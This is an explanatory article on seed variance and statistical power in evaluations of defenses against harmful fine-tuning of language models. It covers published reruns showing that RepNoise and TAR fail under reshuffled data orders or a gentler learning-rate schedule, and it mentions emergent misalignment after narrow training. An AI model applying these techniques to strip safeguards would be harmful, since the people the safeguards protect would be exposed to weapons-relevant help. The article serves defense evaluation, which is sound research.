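# Seed variance and statistical power in evaluations of fine-tuning attacks

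## What does a test of a defense against harmful fine-tuning measure?

Harmful fine-tuning means further training a safety-trained language model so that it complies with harmful requests. Developers train large language models to refuse help with things like violence, fraud or weapons. This refusal behavior depends on the model's weights, the same adjustable numbers that determine everything else the model can do. Fine-tuning changes those weights using a fairly small set of new examples. Customers use it to adapt a general model to their own task, but it can also weaken the model's refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that refusals weaken, to a lesser extent, even when the data are ordinary and the user means no harm.

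Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, which change a model or its training to try to keep it safe after harmful fine-tuning. They usually test a defense by attacking the protected model and then measuring the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful response. This share is the attack success rate (ASR), which some papers call the harmful score. A low ASR counts as evidence that the defense works, but chance affects nearly every step that produces the ASR.

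### Open weights and fine-tuning services

In the open-weight setting, the attacker downloads the published weights, chooses the data, training method and length of training, and can rerun the attack at will. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) limits only the attacker's computing power. It assumes that nobody will use a large fraction of the compute needed to train the original model, since with that much the attacker could train a model without safeguards. The attacker still has a large advantage because, as *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out, the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker controls every update afterwards. Developers have begun to run such attacks on their own models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes fine-tuning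 the company's gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to study the risks of releasing it.

In the fine-tuning service setting, a customer uploads a dataset, and the provider runs the training, hosts the result and keeps the weights. Researchers simulate an attack by mixing some harmful examples into an ordinary task dataset. The provider can filter the data, watch the training and limit the number of jobs, so an attacker gets fewer tries than one who has the weights. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The software company Tessl (2026) noted that managed fine-tuning of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude was still available through cloud platforms at the time.

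The setting limits which defenses make sense. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, sort defenses by when they act: before release, during the customer's fine-tuning, or after it. The second and third kinds need a provider who controls the training, so only the first can protect open weights. These six defenses all act before release:

- Vaccine: Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, deliberately disturb the model's internal representations of text during safety training, so that refusals survive the drift that harmful data cause later.
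- RepNoise: Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, push the representations of harmful text toward random noise, which leaves an attacker less to recover.
- TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance): Tamirisa and colleagues simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the safeguard outlasts them.
- Booster: Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, train the model so that a simulated step of harmful training reduces its error on harmful examples as little as possible.
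- SEAM: Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tie harmful and harmless learning together, so that training on harmful data wrecks the model's general ability.
- BECON: Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, shape the error surface for harmful data to be flat near the released weights and very unevenly curved, which slows harmful training down.

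### One evaluation, step by step

A team first builds the defended model by training a model with the defense's own objective on small batches of examples. A random number generator decides which examples go in each batch and, for TAR, which simulated attack comes next. The seed is the number that starts this generator, and using the same seed again reproduces the same choices. The defense seed is the seed used in this step. A different defense seed produces a different defended model, which may be somewhat stronger or weaker.

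Trying several defense seeds is slow because each one requires building the defended model again. In the Booster experiments of Huang and colleagues, this took 1.86 hours, nearly nineteen times as long as the 0.10 hours the fine-tuning attack took.

The next step is the attack run, which is one complete fine-tuning of one released model under one setting and one attack seed. The seed determines the order of the training data, and often also which examples the researchers draw from a larger pool. The order affects the result because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Many evaluations use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called an adapter. Some of the adapter's weights start at random values, which the seed also determines.

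Training runs with identical seeds can still produce different models. Computers round when they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and graphics processors do not always add them in the same order. The differences are tiny at first but can grow over many updates.

A team can also turn off the randomness in its evaluation. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that the original RepNoise code neither shuffled the training data nor sampled the responses, so every rerun produced the same score. Those identical scores come from only one of an enormous number of possible data orders, so they don't show how much the result would vary under others. Reruns with shuffling turned on have overturned published results.

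The attacked model then answers a set of harmful prompts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) used 440 prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. To test Booster, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts from the test portion of BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. The choice of prompts also adds random variation, since another 440 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different ASR.

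The wording of each response can also vary by chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature governs how the software picks among them. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable piece, so the response is repeatable apart from the hardware effects. At a higher temperature, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so the same model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next.

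A judge, meaning a classifier or another language model, then labels each response harmful or not. Fraser and colleagues used SORRY-Bench's judge, a small language model trained on 2,640 human-labelled examples, at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, a judge's labels can vary randomly between runs, and any judge makes some mistakes.

Finally the team averages the labels. If *yᵢ* is 1 when the response to prompt *i* is harmful and 0 when it is not, then over *n* prompts

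ASR = (*y₁* + *y₂* + … + *yₙ*) / *n*.

Several of the defense papers average something else. Rosati and colleagues and Wang and colleagues take the mean of a classifier's score for the label "harmful", so a response can count as partly harmful. Hossain and colleagues use a judge that grades each response from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness. In the main test of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons knowledge, where guessing gives 25% and a successful attack raises the score. The standard scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, so it involves no response sampling or judge, but the other random choices remain.

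Some papers also use the score to decide whether an attack succeeded. Rosati and colleagues define an attack as successful when the chosen harm measure *g* exceeds a threshold *φ* that the defender has set. They consider a defense viable if reaching that threshold takes more training steps than the attacker can run. Chance matters most when the average score over many seeds is close to *φ*, because the same attack on the same defended model will then succeed with some seeds and fail with others.

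Experimenters can separate these sources by repeating one step and holding the others fixed. Fraser and colleagues did this with undefended models and harmless training data. They scored a single fine-tuned model five times at temperature 0.7, which isolates the effect of response sampling. They also fine-tuned five models that differed only in seed and scored each at temperature zero, which isolates the effect of the training seed. When they scored those five models at 0.7 instead, the two effects compounded.

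### The statistics in brief

The standard deviation describes how far individual results typically lie from their average, and is calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from that average. The run-to-run spread is the standard deviation of ASR across attack runs that differ only in seed. A yes-or-no outcome that is "yes" with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.5, or 50 percentage points, at *p* = 0.5.

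The standard error describes how far the average of a fresh sample would typically land from the true value. For *n* independent results, it equals the standard deviation divided by √*n*. Suppose an attacked model answers 440 prompts and the judge labels half the responses harmful. The standard deviation is 50 points, so the standard error is 50/√440, or about 2.4 points. With an ASR of 10%, it would be about 1.4 points. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many prompts. Graded scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a larger standard deviation than yes-or-no labels with the same mean, so the yes-or-no calculation gives an upper limit on their standard error.

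The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (1.96) on either side of the estimate, here from 45.3% to 54.7%. Over many studies, about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value.

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. If two attacked models have true ASRs of 50% and 45%, and each is tested on its own sample of 440 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect that difference only about a third of the time. If the second model's true ASR were 40%, power would rise to about 85%. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study of this size is therefore very weak evidence against a five-point gap.

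All of these figures account only for chance variation in the choice of prompts. They describe one attacked model from one attack run. A second run with a new seed produces a different model with its own true ASR, and testing the first model on more prompts can't show how much the two ASRs differ.

### Errors that repetition cannot shrink

The errors discussed so far are random and average out as the sample grows. Systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, so repeating the experiment makes the estimate more precise without removing the error. For example, a judge that misclassifies rambling refusals as compliance will inflate the ASR of every run.

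The question format can distort results as much as the judge can. Qi and colleagues tested an early released version of a TAR-defended model whose accuracy on the biology questions was near the 25% guessing level. When they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and took the answers from its full responses, accuracy rose above 45%. The weights were unchanged, so the first format had failed to elicit knowledge that the model still held, and repeating the test in that format would not have revealed it.

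Stopping an attack too early can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to each of four models and continued the same harmful training for three full passes through the data, at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended up more harmful than it was at release. An evaluation that always stops after a few steps could miss this even with a hundred seeds.

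Whether an error counts as random also depends on what the experimenters repeat. Suppose a team builds one defended model, attacks it with five seeds, and scores all five results on the same prompts. Averaging the results reduces the error from the choice of attack seed, but not the error from the choice of defense seed or prompts, because all five runs share those. The runs are good evidence about that one model, which may be all that someone using a particular released model needs. Supporting a claim about the defense as a method requires several defended models, each built from a different seed.

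## How much do results vary between fine-tuning runs on an undefended model?

Run-to-run spread is simplest to measure on an undefended model, because there is no defense seed to account for. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two harmless instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each with 14,624 question-and-answer pairs. They ran each of the four combinations of model and dataset with five different seeds, and scored every resulting model on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts after each of five epochs, or full passes through the data.

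Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. The variation was widest for the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, which fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Those two numbers are the lowest and highest of five scores, not a confidence interval. A range tends to widen as runs are added, while a confidence interval for the average narrows. Five draws from a normal distribution have an average range of about 2.33 standard deviations, so a 9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points between runs. Some of that probably comes from response sampling, since this case appears to be from the tests at temperature 0.7. With 440 prompts and an average score near 0.78, response sampling can contribute a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points. Independent variances add,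 so training contributes at least √(3.9² − 2.0²), or about 3.3 points.

The usual spread in these experiments is probably smaller, because this was the most extreme of twenty combinations of model, dataset and epoch. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

Still, a difference of a few points can reverse a conclusion. The Llama models' average harmfulness over five seeds was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at zero. But Fraser and colleagues point out that the bands for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a team with a single fine-tuned model could have concluded otherwise.

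They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's fine-tuning service. One job cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, so they ran five seeds on Alpaca only, for about $87 in total. The five models again differed widely at both temperatures, but on average they were *safer* than the original. OpenAI did not disclose its training method, and the job logs showed a safety evaluation before release, so the company may have added safeguards during or after training. Both the average and the spread therefore reflect the whole service and can't tell us much about training itself. Partway through, OpenAI also flagged the account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten benchmark prompts on political persuasion, which the team then dropped.

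### Partly successful attacks vary more

Fraser and colleagues used harmless data. The best measurement for an actual attack on an undefended model is in the appendix to the SEAM paper. Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B at five learning rates, repeating each attack twenty times with different seeds. A higher learning rate moves the weights further with each update, which makes the attack stronger. The score is the average of a classifier's harmfulness ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100.

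| Learning rate, relative to the weakest | Mean harmfulness score | Standard deviation over 20 runs | Standard deviation expected from the limits of the scale alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 | 77.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 78.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The standard deviation at the lowest learning rate is more than three times that at the next rate up, and seven times that at the highest. Twenty runs are enough to trust this difference. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is 4.9 to 9.5 points at the lowest rate and 1.4 to 2.8 points at the next.

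The larger spread at the weakest learning rate is unlikely to arise just because scores have more room to vary near the middle of a scale than near its ends. The last column of the table tests this by rescaling the 0.9 points in the bottom row by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the mean score. This would raise the spread at the weakest learning rate to only 1.1 points. Noise in the responses is also an unlikely explanation, since it would have to be several times larger in one row than in the others.

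A better explanation is that the weakest attack stopped while harmfulness was still climbing. Suppose the score is a function *f* of the attack's progress *x*, and the seed makes some runs progress a little faster than others. Then

standard deviation of score ≈ |*f* ′(*x*)| × standard deviation of *x*,

where *f* ′ is the slope of the curve. On a plateau the slope is near zero, and fast and slow runs end up with the same score. On the steep part, small differences in progress become large differences in score. Between the two weakest learning rates the mean rises by 30 points. If it rises evenly with the logarithm of the learning rate, one standard deviation of luck in the seed is worth about a 20% change in learning rate.

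Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions, provides some evidence of variation between seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. A judge scored the models' completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Two models scored significantly lower after insecure code than after secure code with both seeds, and three more did so with only one seed. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between the insecure and secure versions was 0.99 points with one seed and 2.06 with the other.

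Schreiber and Goldstein also saved the models at intervals during the 40 training steps, which shows roughly when the damage began. In the three models where the seeds disagreed, the last safe checkpoint on the affected seed came between steps 28 and 36. Training ended soon after the effect appeared, so a slightly slower run could easily have missed it. In the two models where the seeds agreed, the last safe checkpoint came between steps 8 and 24. Even among these, Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 with one seed but only until step 12 with the other, so testing at step 20 would have given opposite results.

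In a less direct comparison, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained classifiers to recognize unsafe prompts, with 15 seeds per method. At learning rates fixed in advance, the run-to-run spread differed fivefold between LoRA and full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, on one model, and LoRA had a tail of poor runs. At the learning rates selected later, every LoRA run scored within one percentage point of full fine-tuning's median.

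The results of Fraser and colleagues fit this pattern less well. Their widest band lies between 0.73 and 0.82, where Wang and colleagues found spreads of only one or two points. The two experiments differ in model, data and scoring, and the Llama model may still have been getting worse after four epochs, but a high score alone doesn't guarantee a small spread. In the SEAM table, the learning rate and the degree of success change together, so we can't tell which of them matters. A cleaner test would keep the learning rate fixed and measure the spread at many points during training.

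If the slope explanation is right, spreads measured on undefended models may be a poor guide to spreads on defended ones. Most defenses are designed to slow an attack. A defense that partly works will leave the model on the steep part of the curve when the evaluation stops, so its results will vary more than the undefended model's.

### What recent studies report about seeds

Few studies of emergent misalignment measure how much results vary between fine-tuning runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one fine-tuning seed each, and acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates leave out most of the variation between training runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds but reports only the mean. Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds per model, which is enough to show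 that runs disagree but nearly useless for estimating a standard deviation, because the 95% confidence interval runs from under half the estimate to about 32 times it.

Small evaluations can also make runs look more different than they are. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Among pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training error and a better alignment score, they recorded the largest gap in alignment score. This gap shrank roughly as a power law as they added evaluation data, so much of the apparent difference between runs was probably measurement error. They varied the schedule rather than the seed, but the same could happen in any comparison of runs on a few dozen questions.

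### What a seed changes

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used one seed for both the data order and the adapter's starting values, as LoRA runs typically do. With everything else fixed and no randomness in the responses, the variation between its training runs was about twice the sampling error usually reported in such evaluations. Because the data order and starting values shared a seed, the results don't show how much of the variation came from each.

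Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated two sources of variation in BERT, an older and smaller language model. They fine-tuned it hundreds of times on each of four language tasks, using one seed for the data order and another for the starting values of the newly added output layer. The two contributed about equally to the variation in test performance, and some starting values did well on all the tasks. Mosbach and colleagues (2021), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced the outright failure of some runs to vanishing gradients, meaning that the training signal had become too weak to move part of the network. Even among runs that reached the same training error, they found noticeable differences in test performance.

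The same separation is possible for a fine-tuning attack. An experimenter can save one freshly initialized adapter and load it into every run, so that only the data order changes. Giving the data shuffler its own fixed seed does the reverse. Repeating a run with both fixed shows the effect of hardware nondeterminism, the tiny rounding differences between otherwise identical runs. With several orders, several adapters and repeated runs of every pairing, the variance splits into four parts:

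total variance = starting values + data order + interaction + hardware.

The interaction is the part that depends on the particular pairing, for instance when a data order works well with one adapter and badly with another.

It is easy to leave a source of randomness fixed by accident when changing the seed. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, reports standard deviations over three seeds. Its appendix explains that the seed did not affect data shuffling, so all three runs used the data in the same order. A reader could not tell from the phrase "three seeds" alone that the reported spread covers the starting values and whatever else the seed controlled, but not the data order.

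Changing one factor at a time isn't enough either, because the effects overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models from scratch, five for each condition. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0076 when only the starting values varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the effects were independent and additive, the last figure would have been about 0.0105. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar overlap in image generators, where the separate sources added up to 14% more spread than was observed when all of them varied. The size of the overlap differs, though. In the language models, either factor alone produced roughly 90% of the full spread, while in the image generators starting values alone produced 67% and data order alone 51%.

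*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) paired the starting values from each of ten pretraining seeds with the data order from each. A seed's original score had almost no correlation with how well its starting values did with other data orders (−0.12) or how well its data order did with other starting values (0.02). This looks like a strong interaction between starting values and data order, whereas Dodge and colleagues found some starting values that were generally good. But the grid has only one run per pairing, so some of the apparent interaction could be hardware nondeterminism.

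### How much comes from hardware, and how much from data order

Estimates of the hardware effect differ. *AQLoRA* (2026), a study of a memory-saving form of LoRA, compared runs on an ordinary accuracy test. The standard deviation was 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 across six runs with different seeds. On those numbers, changing the seed added almost nothing to the spread. But three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation. In the same study, the ratio between two methods' variances was 71 after three seeds each and fell to 1.9 when each method was run with a fourth.

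Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found the opposite in safety training, and their study isolates the effect of data order more clearly than any other in this area. They reproduced the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. In the last stage, the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They updated all the existing weights and added no new ones, so the seed controlled only the order of the examples. They ran this stage with three seeds, repeated one of the runs unchanged, and measured how often each resulting model refused prompts from seven public sources.

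| Prompt source | Difference in refusal rate, same data order repeated (points) | Largest difference among three data orders (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench behaviors | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| HarmBench human jailbreaks | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard-1K | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| XSTest | 0.2 | 3.3 |

On average, the differences in the right-hand column are about nine times those in the left. The comparison is slightly unfair because the largest gap among three runs is usually wider than the gap between two, which alone would produce a ratio of about 1.5. The widest gap, on OR-Bench, is for harmless prompts that sound harmful, but the gaps on harmful prompts are also several points wide.

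Chang and colleagues also ran a larger check of the hardware effect. They trained twelve models twice, using the same seeds but dividing the work differently among graphics processors. In all twelve pairs, the average rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts (harmful requests wrapped in text meant to defeat refusals) changed by less than one point. Rounding differences matter more over a much longer training run. When Chang and colleagues repeated a model's entire pretraining from its original seed, the weights ended up almost as far from the original as those of a model with a different seed.

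Data order affected how often the models complied much more than it affected which prompts worked. Across 150 models built from 25 pretraining datasets, the seed of the safety training accounted for 19% of the variance in average compliance (95% interval 11% to 37%). Two models that differed only in that seed had nearly the same pattern of compliance across prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise.

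This evidence is about building refusals through a long training process that updates every weight. Fine-tuning attacks remove refusals, often in a short LoRA run, and there is little evidence on how data order affects them. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, found that shuffling the ten training examples of an earlier attack on Llama-2-7B lowered its ASR from 78% to 8% in the worst case. Order can therefore matter a lot, but the original order was chosen deliberately, so the drop is weak evidence of how much ASR usually differs between two random orders.

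*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) includes a simple mathematical model of why order matters. One harmful example sits at position *i* in a sequence of *T* training examples, and the rest are safe. The model has a single weight, *θ*, which starts at zero. The harmful example sets it to *ηY*, where *η* is the step size and *Y* is the harmful example's label, and each later safe example multiplies it by (1 − *η*). At the end,

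*θ* = *ηY*(1 − *η*)^(*T* − *i*).

With a step size of 0.1, ten later safe examples leave 35% of the harmful effect and fifty leave about 0.5%. Only the order of the data differs between the two cases. A real language model is far more complicated, but this suggests that order should matter most when an attacker mixes harmful examples into ordinary data, as in the fine-tuning service setting. It should matter less when every example pushes toward compliance, because later examples then undo less of the effect of earlier ones.

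A seed might also affect different models in similar ways if it gives them all the same data order. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, the same seed produced the larger effect in all five models that showed an effect. A shared data order could explain this, but by chance alone, one of the two seeds would produce the larger effect in all five models one time in sixteen. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, LoRA and full fine-tuning shared starting values and batch order for each of the 15 seeds, but their results had a correlation of −0.36, so seeds that gave high results with one method did not tend to give high results with the other.

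Researchers have hardly isolated the effect of data order in harmful fine-tuning. Fraser and colleagues changed the seed and the shuffle together, and Wang and colleagues do not say what their seeds controlled. The closest to an isolated test is a rerun of the RepNoise defense in which only the data shuffling changed. No published study seems to have run an attack with every pairing of several data orders and adapter starting values, and repeated each pairing. Such a study would take little computing time for small models. One attack run took 0.10 hours in the Booster experiments, so testing five data orders with five adapter starting values, with two runs of each pairing, would take about five hours of training.

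## Do published defenses hold when the same attack is rerun with new seeds?

In December 2024, Qi and colleagues reran the published attacks on two defenses, RepNoise and TAR, and each defense failed in some runs. Both were well suited to a retest because their developers had stated which attackers the defense should stop and what would count as failure. Both teams had also released a defended model and their code, so the original evaluations could be repeated almost exactly. Later work has measured the run-to-run spread for BECON and SEAM, and it differs greatly from one defense to another.

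### RepNoise with the training data shuffled

Rosati and colleagues reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat defended with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues attacked the same released model with the same code, settings and data, and scored the results with the same classifier. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples. They ran each attack five times with different seeds, at three learning rates and two dataset sizes.

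The responses still involved no random sampling, so the differences between runs came from the order of the training data, apart from any hardware effects.

At two of the three learning rates, the highest of the five harmfulness scores nearly matched the score of undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. So anyone with the released weights could have broken the defense by running the published attack a few more times.

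The rerun attack does not appear to have been stronger than the original, because the original code reproduced the published results when Qi and colleagues left shuffling off. The published scores also lay within the range of the five new runs, but this is only modest evidence, because a wide range includes many possible scores. Rosati and colleagues had reported their scores correctly, but each score came from a single data order, and other orders gave much worse results.

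The original RepNoise evaluation also had a systematic error that running more seeds would not have revealed. About 75% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. Qi and colleagues therefore ran a further test with attack and test questions that did not overlap with each other or with the defense's training data. Using their own training code, they found no significant difference in harmfulness between attacked models with and without RepNoise.

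### TAR and the biosecurity questions

The version of TAR that Qi and colleagues tested is meant to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological weapons. The test for this knowledge is WMDP-Bio, the 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that the questions test expert-level knowledge in the same field rather than asking for hazardous information directly, on the assumption that a model without this expert knowledge would lack the hazardous knowledge too.

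WMDP-Bio accuracy measures how often a model answers multiple-choice questions correctly, while an attack success rate (ASR) measures how often it complies with harmful requests. The two can differ because a model may refuse to share what it knows, or comply without knowing anything useful. Before any attack, the TAR-defended model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP-Bio. But it complied with 32% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 22% for the undefended model, so TAR had made it less safe on that measure.

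The two scales also have different end points. The undefended model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers about 71% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, so a successful attack raises accuracy from about 25% toward 71%. At 60%, the attack has restored roughly three-quarters of the accuracy the defense removed.

Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely, while the third brought accuracy back to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times on the released model, using the original code. The published accuracies again lay within the range of the new runs, but the best of the five runs reached more than 60% for all three attacks.

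The differences between runs must come from the training, because every run answered the same questions and the scoring involves no response sampling or judge. Even if each run had received its own sample of 1,273 questions, the standard error would have been only about 1.4 points, too small to explain such large differences.

Qi and colleagues had to work around a problem in the code to get this variation. The TAR code asked for shuffled data, but a later step in the software could put the examples back in a fixed order or replace the user's seed with a default one, so they shuffled the dataset before that step. Without the fix, a team could have run the attack with five different seeds, trained on the same data order every time, and concluded that the defense was very stable.

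In the MIT master's thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR succeeds from some initializations and fails from others. The thesis covered both full fine-tuning and methods that train only a small number of weights. Full fine-tuning adds no new weights that need random starting values, so "initialization" there probably refers to the seed of the whole run. Zhang found that TAR made models more resistant than having no safeguard, but noted that a single successful attack is enough to make a model available for harmful use.

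The claims for TAR have become more modest. In their 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguard even after thousands of fine-tuning steps. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they changed this to hundreds of steps and averaged their results over several seeds and 26 attacks. On the biosecurity questions, average accuracy after an attack is 35.2% with TAR and 70.5% without it.

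That is a large difference, but an average of 35.2% could still include some runs in which the defense failed completely. Accuracy with TAR was 28.1% before the attacks. If every run had either stayed at 28.1% or risen to 70.5%, an average of 35.2% would mean that the attack had fully succeeded in about one run in six.

### Why runs can split into failures and full recoveries

To find out why some attacks on TAR fail, Qi and colleagues plotted the training error, or loss, at each step. In two of the attacks that sometimes failed, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps instead of falling, and the gradients were extremely large at the same point. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to the model's weights, so a very large one can push the weights much too far. Qi and colleagues suspect that these oversized changes damaged the model and left it unable to answer the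 questions.

They tested this idea by changing the learning rate schedule so that the first updates were smaller. The jump in the loss mostly disappeared, and the loss fell smoothly toward zero. The attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, whereas the original version had sometimes failed. This is good evidence that TAR's protection depends heavily on unstable early training, although the new schedule also reduced the learning rate later in the run, which may have contributed to the attack's success.

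Tamirisa and colleagues saw a similar weakness while developing TAR. When they trained a model to maximize the attacker's loss, the loss exploded for the first few steps of a simulated attack but stayed low afterwards. They switched to a different training objective, which kept the simulated attacks from succeeding at any step. The results of Qi and colleagues suggest that against real attacks, which last much longer, much of the protection still comes from the first few steps.

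This kind of instability can make results vary much more for a defended model than for an undefended one. When the first updates are very large, the outcome depends heavily on which examples come first. Under some data orders, the early updates wreck the model and the attack fails, while under others training proceeds normally after the first few steps.

Attack runs that get past a defense can restore the suppressed capability almost completely, probably because the defense never removed the underlying knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the TAR model on data without the restricted biology material also restored much of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio. Training the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness to answer harmful questions. If these defenses had erased the information, unrelated data could not have restored it.

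A simple model shows what such a split does to the statistics. Suppose that a share *q* of runs recover fully and end with a high score *H*, while the rest fail and end with a low score *L*. Ignoring any smaller variation within the two groups,

mean = *L* + *q*(*H* − *L*),

standard deviation = (*H* − *L*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

If half of all runs fail and end at 25%, and the other half succeed and end at 65%, the mean is 45% and the standard deviation is 20 points. A reader who saw only the mean might think the attack typically recovers part of the knowledge, but no run ends near 45%.

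The spread can also look deceptively small when successful attacks are rare. If only one run in twenty succeeds, all five runs in a set of five will fail about 77% of the time. Their scores will then be nearly identical, and the defense will look strong and stable.

This differs from the explanation for undefended models, where scores spread because runs progress at slightly different speeds along a steep curve. Differences in speed should produce one broad cluster of scores, whereas early damage should produce two. With further training, slower runs should catch up, but a badly damaged model may not recover. Five runs per attack are too few to show which pattern TAR's results follow. Qi and colleagues showed the jump in the loss only for TAR, so RepNoise may vary for a different reason.

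### Different training code, different results

Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with their own training code, built on a widely used Hugging Face trainer. The attacks on RepNoise became more successful and more consistent, and left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became more consistent and generally more successful.

However, the RepNoise comparison changed more than the trainer. The original code trained the model to predict all of the text in each example, including the question and the padding (filler that brings short examples up to a common length). The new code trained it only on the responses. Qi and colleagues also sampled the model's responses at a temperature of 0.9, while the original code always picked the most probable text. Any of these changes could have affected the scores.

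The TAR comparison is easier to interpret because the attack data and the main training settings stayed the same, and the multiple-choice scoring does not depend on how the software samples responses. The difference therefore probably comes from how the two programs carry out the training.

In both cases, the defense developers' code produced weaker attacks than the standard trainer did. This error is systematic, so more seeds would not expose it, and an attacker can avoid it by using better code. Qi and colleagues recommend testing defenses with attack code that many people already use and have checked.

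### A ranking that depended on one seed

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared BECON with RepNoise and TAR in the open-weight setting. They used a single seed for each result to save computing time. They varied the attack's learning rate and number of epochs, and used a classifier to measure the attack success rate on 699 harmful prompts. They built, attacked and tested the defenses on separate sets of examples, which avoids the overlap in the original RepNoise evaluation.

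RepNoise had a clearly lower attack success rate than BECON in two of these comparisons. The rates were 15.74% for RepNoise and 27.47% for BECON after 20 epochs, and 9.63% and 34.33% at five times the standard learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues then repeated both comparisons with two more seeds.

| Attack setting | Defense | ASR, first seed (%) | ASR, second seed (%) | ASR, third seed (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
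|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

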